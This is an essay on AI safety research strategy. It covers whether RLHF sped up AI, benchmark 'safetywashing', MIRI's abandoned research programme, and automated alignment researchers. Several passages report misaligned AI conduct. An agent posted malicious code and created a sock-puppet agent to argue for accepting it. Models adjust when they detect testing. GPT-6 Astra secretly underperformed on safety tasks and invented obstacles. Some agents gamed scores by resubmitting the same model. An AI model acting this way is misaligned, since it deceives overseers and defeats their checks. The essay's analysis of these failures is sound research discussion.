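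The commercial value became clear in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on answers written by people and then with RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, the extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. That November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained to hold conversations using a similar method.

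The extra training added few new facts to GPT-3. It mostly made the model better at using its existing knowledge to do what people asked, which alignment researchers wanted and customers would pay for.

Developers now also train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks and penalising them when an imperfect monitor catches a safety violation. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses this kind of training.

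### Christiano's estimate of the harm

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). In a footnote he added later, he made what he called a wild guess that he had been among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, though not among the top ten. He thought he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These estimates cover his work on early language models as well as on RLHF.

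He reached such a small number by asking what would have happened without him. RLHF was not yet important to AI companies' profits, and he thought they could do nearly as well by training models to imitate good answers. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone else would develop it. Having it early let safety researchers see how it failed and start on better methods, such as using AI assistants to help people judge difficult answers.

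A reader objected that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, has real effects. That is true of the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF arrived two years early, AI companies gained two years along with the safety researchers. His defence therefore holds only if the early years were worth more to safety than to business. This is plausible, because there was little business in language models before 2020. However, he conceded that the methods he had hoped to build on RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Safety researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked meanwhile on ideas that suited smaller models.

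Christiano also thought that losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because so few people were then working to reduce the risk from AI. But the lost week was in 2018 only if public concern and safety research also started growing a week earlier, and it isn't clear that they did. Otherwise, safety researchers will lose a week just before dangerous AI arrives, when Christiano expects most of the useful work to happen.

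His guess about himself is also a reason to doubt the assumption, made by the commenter on Conjecture's post, that safety research speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as direct capabilities work does. Thousands of people worked on AI between 2017 and 2020, so anyone among the top 100 sped it up much more than the average capabilities researcher did. An average for all safety research is a poor guide to the effects of the rare project that succeeds, which is what a moonshot's backers hope theirs will be.

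### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF?

The main objection in the comments was about ChatGPT, which one commenter thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. The commenter argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and had thereby done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. In a later comment on Christiano's post, they raised their estimate of its impact by half, after the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. They also doubted that somebody else would soon have done the same. The only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

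Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. People would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did in March 2023.

OpenAI trained one earlier model to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and another with RLHF. Christiano considered the RLHF model a real but modest improvement. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may also have trained the two models on different data.

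The commenter found better support in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and the commenter thought its behaviour made it commercially hopeless. Another reader replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. A third suggested that RLHF may mainly prevent terrible answers rather than improve good ones. That would explain most of the evidence on both sides and make RLHF more important commercially than Christiano thought, because companies hesitate to release a product that might insult users.

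By the end, the two sides were closer than they had seemed. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to annual AI investment of $200–500 billion, and guessed that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected much of the new money to go to companies trying to build AGI. The commenter also credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or at least four to eight weeks.

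Nobody has measured any of this. The commenter also worried that ChatGPT had made AI harder to regulate by drawing large, less careful companies into the race, an effect that an estimate in weeks leaves out.

### Learning to please the grader

RLHF could also give false assurance, by training a model to stop behaving badly only where people can see it. In 2023, Christiano accepted that some outputs look fine but are bad. He doubted that this made RLHF harmful, because developers could still study models trained without it, and would hide the same problems with cruder methods if RLHF didn't exist. He already expected simple versions of RLHF to run into trouble as AI became more capable.

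In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned publicly that the trouble had begun and that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that AI systems are learning to game their grading. Christiano's example was a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete a challenge. When a person got in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for accepting the code. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano also said AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting to what they think the evaluator wants.

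Training can produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent earns one point for finishing a task and loses two if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. If it follows the rules, it finishes half its tasks and averages 0.5 points per task. If it breaks them, it finishes 90% of its tasks and the monitor catches it 10% of the time, which averages 0.7 points, so training will favour breaking the rules.

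This doesn't show that RLHF has made developers complacent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. A customer or minister who sees only a polite chatbot has less reason to distinguish between current and future models.

Christiano now wants AI companies to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on their work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." In an interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he says his main reason is that the companies cannot yet protect their models and research from theft. He sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down. He expects better grading to help for only the next few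 generations of models.

This is compatible with his 2023 defence, in which he argued that acceleration did little harm partly because the danger was far away. It also means that a moonshot that leaked a useful algorithm today would do more harm than RLHF did in 2017, even if it saved AI companies the same amount of time.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence by examining whether the tests researchers use to measure safety mostly measure capability. The researchers combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models. That score accounted for about 71% of the differences between the models' results on those tests. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on capability as on each safety test.

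A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, a task used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
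| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people of different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to get round its rules | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

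Scores on around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The strength of the correlation can also depend on the formula used to compute the score. Two common measures of whether a model is as confident as it should be had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%.

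MT-Bench is the most relevant test here, because RLHF trains models to give answers people prefer. But critics of safety research can easily read too much into its 78.7% correlation with capabilities. The correlation shows that more capable models give answers people like better, not that research on people's preferences made the models more capable. InstructGPT is better evidence that such research improves capabilities, because OpenAI started from GPT-3 and changed how it was trained. The correlation does undermine the case for the research's benefits, because a safety team that speeds up AI can't justify doing so by pointing to a higher score that a bigger model would have achieved anyway.

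Later studies only partly confirm these results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Scores on ethics and bias tests correlated more closely with capability than with scores on other tests of the same trait, but scores on tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests did not. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024. Scores on tests with the same format, such as multiple choice, also tended to correlate, whatever the tests were meant to measure. Some of the high correlations in the 2024 study may therefore reflect how well models handle a particular test format.

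The connection is weaker in tests of what models do. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 10% between how highly users rated a model and how safely it behaved. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) found that models with more knowledge completed more tasks, with a correlation of 60% across 20 models, but were somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding these behaviors was −44% across 21 models but only −16% in an expanded group of 40, so it may not be reliable.

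A test can also be independent of capability and still be a poor measure of safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 data and found that many of the tests that had not tracked capability hardly agreed with each other. The 2024 team also expects its figures to change, and notes in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, that TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to model size when models were weaker.

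Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that bigger models won't solve. This would waste less effort and might reduce the acceleration. A method that removes a model's knowledge of biological weapons gives AI companies much less to sell than one that makes all its answers more useful.

### Companies founded out of concern for safety

Christiano thought the best argument against safety-minded researchers was that they had helped to train language models at all, which he considered more serious than their work on RLHF. Critics make a similar charge against whole companies. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they worried about who would control powerful AI, and former employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic in 2021. The critics say each new company brought in more investors and gave its rivals another reason to hurry. Anthropic's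 founders reply that powerful AI is coming whether or not they build it, so it is better to have cautious developers at the front, where they can study the most capable models and push competitors towards safer practices. Christiano's defence of RLHF also assumed that others would have done the work anyway. That argument weakens as a company pulls further ahead, because it is then doing things before its rivals would have done them.

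### Comparing a moonshot with the work it replaces

For a researcher who would otherwise do incremental work, the risk that a moonshot speeds up AI should be compared with the same risk from that incremental work. People who warn about this risk often compare the moonshot with doing nothing instead. In a hypothetical example, a team could either improve RLHF, which would bring AGI two weeks closer, or join one of two moonshots.

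| The team's choice | Average acceleration | Compared with improving RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improve RLHF | 2 weeks | – |
| Emulation, with a 10% chance of leaking a discovery worth a year | 5.2 weeks | 3.2 weeks more |
| Verification, with a 5% chance of leaking one worth ten weeks | 0.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks less |

Both moonshots look harmful next to doing nothing, but the team would slow AI down by moving to verification.

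For a neuroscientist who would never otherwise have worked on AI, all 5.2 weeks count against the emulation project. An engineer who would otherwise join a capabilities team might do less harm on the same project. A funder who could leave the money unspent should also compare the project with doing nothing.

The acceleration has to be weighed against what each kind of work achieves. Someone who thinks RLHF and its successors will never align a superintelligence has to count those two weeks as a pure loss, and may reasonably prefer even a moonshot that causes somewhat more acceleration. But anyone who expects incremental work to succeed would accept the two weeks and need a much better reason to move the team.

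## MIRI's research programme and the cost of diverting researchers

When researchers move to a long-shot project, whatever they would otherwise have achieved is lost. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an unusually well-documented case. It spent years on research that it expected most outsiders to dismiss as impractical, regularly published its budgets and staff numbers, and then announced that its main programme had not worked.

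### A search for better concepts

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this assumption was completely wrong. According to MIRI (2024), the institute turned to alignment around 2003, spent several years building a community of people interested in the risks of smarter-than-human AI, and focused on theory from 2013.

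In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) calls the aim of this research "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. For example, mathematicians have developed better concepts since 1700, so a student today can say what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, which the best mathematicians of that time could not. MIRI thought that everyone, including its own staff, was similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal. One of its results, logical induction, describes how a reasoner could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. Machine learning engineers had no use for this result, and MIRI had not expected it to be useful to them.

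In 2017, MIRI began a more ambitious programme to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. It wanted a method that people could understand and aim from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. Soares thought that making existing systems more robust would not be enough, because an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

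The new programme also let MIRI hire good engineers from other fields, because it involved writing experimental software, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close links to logic. Progress on MIRI's earlier theoretical work had depended on a rare kind of mathematician. MIRI more than tripled its spending between 2017 and 2020.

| Year | Spending | Main event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | The new programme begins |
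| 2018 | $3.5 million | MIRI starts keeping most new results private |
| 2019 | about $6 million | The research team grows towards 20 |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | MIRI gives up the programme as its main focus |
| 2022 | $5.4 million | MIRI does less research while it looks for a new plan |
| 2025 | about $7.1 million | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book |
| 2026 | about $8 million (budget) | MIRI plans to expand its public campaign |

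Spending in the first four years was about $19 million, though some of that paid for older theoretical work and for moving staff during the pandemic.

MIRI had aimed to hire about ten researchers in two years (MIRI 2019). By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was about to bring the team to 20. Soares admitted that progress had been slower than he expected, but thought exciting results would come reasonably soon. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (MIRI 2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI kept its older theory team at the same size.

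Soares's 2019 forecast suggests that people running a long-shot project are not well placed to predict whether it will succeed, even when they are candid about its problems. But MIRI gave up its programme while it still had the money to continue, which limited how long researchers were diverted from other work.

### What secrecy protected and what it cost

In November 2018, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

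Soares explained the reason by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper limit instead of a single number, so users know how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and an alignment result like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which its own ideas would resemble.

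Secrecy also changed how people worked. MIRI's researchers said they had been shying away from ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet thought through, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Soares added that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time and did them little good.

By his own account, an early leak would have done little harm, because the algorithms were nowhere near able to sort pictures of cats. The policy was meant to prevent harm from leaks if the research later succeeded. The programme stopped well short of that, so the policy probably never prevented any harm, though outsiders can't check because MIRI published so little of the work.

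Soares had predicted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit, raise money, help other researchers and get useful criticism. Secrecy seems to have hurt recruitment and fundraising less than MIRI feared. MIRI nearly met its hiring target, and in 2020 it received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from others. It might have recruited and raised even more if it had published results to show.

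The loss of outside criticism probably mattered more. If an outside mathematician had spotted a fatal flaw in 2018, MIRI would have saved two years of work by much of its team. A failed project that publishes its methods at least helps others avoid repeating them. Soares couldn't explain MIRI's failure and outsiders couldn't examine it, so another group with a similar idea could learn little from it.

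MIRI's published theory was more useful to other people. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors published a paper, partly written at MIRI, on how a trained system can pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. MIRI was extremely happy with the research it prompted elsewhere.

### From research to campaigning

After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI turned to policy and public communication in 2023. MIRI (2024) explained that alignment research, its own and others', had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It also had more hope of political action, because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously after the release of ChatGPT than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. MIRI's stated objective became persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

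At the end of 2025, about seven people at MIRI worked full-time on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares. A second team worked on how governments could halt the development of superintelligence and check that others had done so. MIRI budgeted $3.2 million for outreach in 2026 and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance (MIRI, 2025). It still supports a small amount of technical alignment work.

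Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a footnote to the announcement that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards.

A commenter on the announcement thought MIRI had given up on theory too soon. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed absolute rest existed, until Einstein dropped that assumption. One failed programme is only weak evidence that every other theory will fail, but it gives no reason to expect the next one to succeed. Unlike alignment researchers, the physicists also weren't working to a deadline.

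### How many people there are to divert

In September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time at organisations doing technical AI safety research, up from about 300 in 2022. Roughly 500 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical projects. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, and if that has continued, it is now nearly 800 people.

| Main area of the organisation | Full-time people, 2025 |
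| --- | --- |
| General or mixed technical research | 210 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside AI systems) | 120 |
| Evaluations (testing what AI systems can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 80 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 30 |
| Security | 20 |
| Theory, including the kind MIRI did | 12 |
| Everything else | 50 |

These totals are rough because they come from a list that one person compiled, largely from organisations' websites. The list puts each organisation under a single heading, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. It includes one organisation twice and misses many Chinese and university groups. A researcher at one academic centre said the centre had about 18 people, not the 10 listed.

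Arb Research also found rapid growth. Its 2025 review of the field has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, partly because the reviewers searched harder. But they spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader found that the titles the review listed for one organisation's work were invented.

Even if the list is off by half, only a very small part of the field works on long shots. Theory accounts for about 2%. The list has one person working on provable safety, at ARIA, and one, Byrnes, working on brain-like AGI, though it doesn't count the teams that ARIA funds. MIRI's programme diverted a larger share of the field in 2020. If the field has grown by 21% a year since then, it had about 240 people that year, and MIRI's 20 researchers made up 8% of them.

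### Moving 20 researchers out of 100

A simple model with invented numbers shows when moving researchers to a long shot is worthwhile. In the model, a hundred researchers do incremental work, and a funder could move 20 of them.

If incremental work can solve the problem, the chance of success is 90% with all 100 researchers and 86% with the remaining 80. If incremental work cannot solve it but a long shot might, the chance of success is 1% without the move and 4% with it. There is also some chance that the move makes no difference, for example because nobody could solve the problem in time. The change in the overall chance of success is therefore:

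change = 3 × (chance that only a long shot can work) − 4 × (chance that incremental work can suffice)

| | Hopeful funder | Pessimistic funder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incremental work can suffice | 40% | 5% |
| Only a long shot can work | 30% | 70% |
| The move makes no difference | 30% | 25% |
| Average loss from the move | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Average gain from the move | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |
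| Net change | −0.7 points | +1.9 points |

The funders agree about what the 20 researchers would achieve in each situation, and reach opposite conclusions only because they disagree about which situation they are in. The move's expected gains equal its expected losses when a world that needs a long shot is one and a third times as likely as a world where incremental work can suffice.

The pessimist's case is stronger than it may look, because the move raises that funder's overall chance of success from 5.2% to 7.1%, an improvement of more than a third. The hopeful funder's chance falls from 36.3% to 35.6%, a relative loss of only about 2%.

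The model leaves out any harm from partial results and any speedup in AI development from mainstream safety methods. Such a speedup would make diverting researchers from those methods less harmful.

### Would they have done incremental work?

In the model, all 20 people would otherwise have done incremental work. If only five would have, and each contributes equally, the loss in cases where incremental work can suffice falls from 4 points to 1, and the hopeful funder's result rises from −0.7 to +0.5. For this funder, the move does harm only if at least 12 of the 20 would have stayed in incremental research.

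MIRI's hires in 2019 suggest that many recruits to a long shot come from outside incremental safety research. One was a mathematics student who had done research on dark matter, and another was an engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI. A third had worked at a data science start-up and then independently on existential risk. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, had joined the year before. MIRI found most of its recruits through workshops for computer scientists, and some attendees went on to other safety organisations. None of the four hires seems to have left a job in incremental safety research, but far fewer such jobs existed then.

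Diverting logicians to a theoretical long shot now takes them away from more valuable work than it did in 2018. A logician who turned MIRI down then might well have stayed at a university, but the same person could now verify security software or check the specifications of AI-written proofs. The change is probably smaller for a neuroscientist who knows how to scan brains, although one who analyses neural activity might be good at interpretability.

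Researchers who join MIRI can also return to incremental work. Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019, now leads alignment research at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, who handled enquiries about MIRI's workshops, now runs Redwood Research, which works out how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Their time at MIRI may have prepared them for incremental work as much as it delayed it. But they are two of the best-known people to pass through MIRI, and nobody appears to have counted those who left the field.

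Junior researchers are less scarce than senior ones. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, at least three times as many as had full-time technical jobs in the field in 2025. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. A long-shot project that hires a fellow with no other offer takes little from other projects, but one that hires an experienced supervisor may also deprive several fellows of training.

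### Diminishing returns and new money

A twentieth researcher usually adds less to a project than the first did. Moving only five people might lose 0.6 points where incremental work can suffice, because the funder can choose those whose departure would harm that work least. It might gain 1.5 points where only a long shot can work, which is half the benefit of moving all 20. The hopeful funder would then come out about 0.2 points ahead, compared with a loss of 0.7 from moving 20. Somebody who expects incremental work to succeed can therefore still want a few people on long shots, especially when only about one researcher in fifty works on theory now.

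This works for a project that five people can do. A handful of mathematicians might find a new concept, but scanning a human brain would take thousands of neuroscientists. Five people who join an emulation project too small to finish may achieve nothing, or only the partial results its critics fear.

Many small projects may also be better than one big one, because nobody knows beforehand which unlikely idea will work. A field might learn more from ten pairs of researchers with different assumptions than from 20 people who share the same ones. Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI instead put most of its effort into a set of ideas from three people.

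Long shots sometimes attract money that incremental work would not have received. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 195 of about 350 donors had never given to it before, and that they gave 38% of the $1.8 million that came from individuals. But they were funding a public campaign, so their gifts don't show that theoretical research would attract new donors.

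MIRI then received two much larger gifts, $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is also the main funder behind Open Philanthropy, which had paid for much of MIRI's research in 2020, and he might otherwise have given the $10 million to another AI safety group. But money is easier to redirect than people are. ARIA, for example, cancelled a funding phase and spent the money on other tools.

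### Is incremental work succeeding?

The most important number in the model is the probability that incremental work can be enough. Some of the best news for incremental work in 2026 came from research that AI agents did themselves.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one kind of bad behaviour at a time to fix in a small AI model. The ten kinds included deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip, and received a score. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge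 or following instructions.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If a model is honest in 40% of cases before training and 91% afterwards, the method has closed 0.51 / 0.60, or 85%, of the gap to full honesty. The agents had to do well on three to five tests of each behaviour at once. The researchers multiplied the results and took a root, so a method that failed to improve the result on one test scored zero overall.

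The agents made progress on all ten behaviours, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their leading methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a harder trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, they closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

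For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising a method for one of seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human one for every behaviour, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* highlights deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human methods averaged 20%. This overstates the difference, because the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The humans also had a single attempt, while the agents could choose the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison.

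These results weaken the claim that incremental work makes no progress, but they are less informative about whether it will be enough. Pessimists worry most about failures that nobody can measure yet, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues make the same point and add that some failures may show up only when an AI system works for days, which would make each experiment slow and could leave progress on alignment behind progress on capabilities. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which companies use heavily.

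OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports more worrying results. Staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as capabilities research and about 10% when they described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

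The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The problem was that the model did worse work without disclosing it. Optimists can reply that people noticed the drop and measured it, which is how incremental research is supposed to work. But a safety team that relied on the model without knowing about the drop would have got about a third less out of it than a capabilities team did.

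Neither result should move either funder very far. To change their mind, the hopeful funder would need evidence that nearly doubled the odds that a long shot is needed, as opposed to incremental work being able to suffice. The pessimist starts with those odds at 14 to 1, and the break-even point is 4 to 3, so only evidence that cut the odds more than tenfold would change the pessimist's mind. Fixing ten well-known faults, most of them in small models, is not that kind of evidence, because pessimists expected weaker systems to be fixable.

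### Do automated researchers make people less scarce?

AI agents already do some research work. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it trains models on, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They had agents research how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision, for about $18,000.

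In both experiments, people had chosen the problem and built the test before the agents started. AI seems to be worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score at least 60% on 92 pairs about 4% of the time, so even the best model's result was only modest evidence of any judgement.

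*IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four other areas of research. It had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified the right topics but rarely the specific approaches that researchers went on to use. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged the AI proposals to be furthest behind the human ones in their chances of success, and closest in presentation.

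If trying out methods takes 60% of a safety team's time and agents take over all of it, the team can do at most two and a half times as much, because the other 40% still takes as long as before. The people who choose problems, design tests and check results then limit how much the team can do. Losing one of them to a long-shot project would leave a group of agents with less to do, so the loss could be greater than the 4 points in the model. Losing someone who mainly ran experiments would matter less than before.

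*Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes using automated researchers to improve the methods for checking alignment work, which would ease this shortage too. Someone would still have to check the agents doing it. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to score higher by chance, and its written reasoning often revealed this intention to the monitors. The researchers do not assume that future agents will be so easy to catch. If an agent did poor work on the checking methods and hid it, as GPT-6 Astra did with other safety research, later mistakes would be harder to find.

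Automation will also help some long shots more than others. AI agents do best when a computer can mark their work, as a proof checker does in formal verification. MIRI's theoretical research had no such check. Soares wrote that its researchers had to recognise progress mostly through abstract arguments and had little to demonstrate. A funder who wants more research of that kind will still have to find people to do it.
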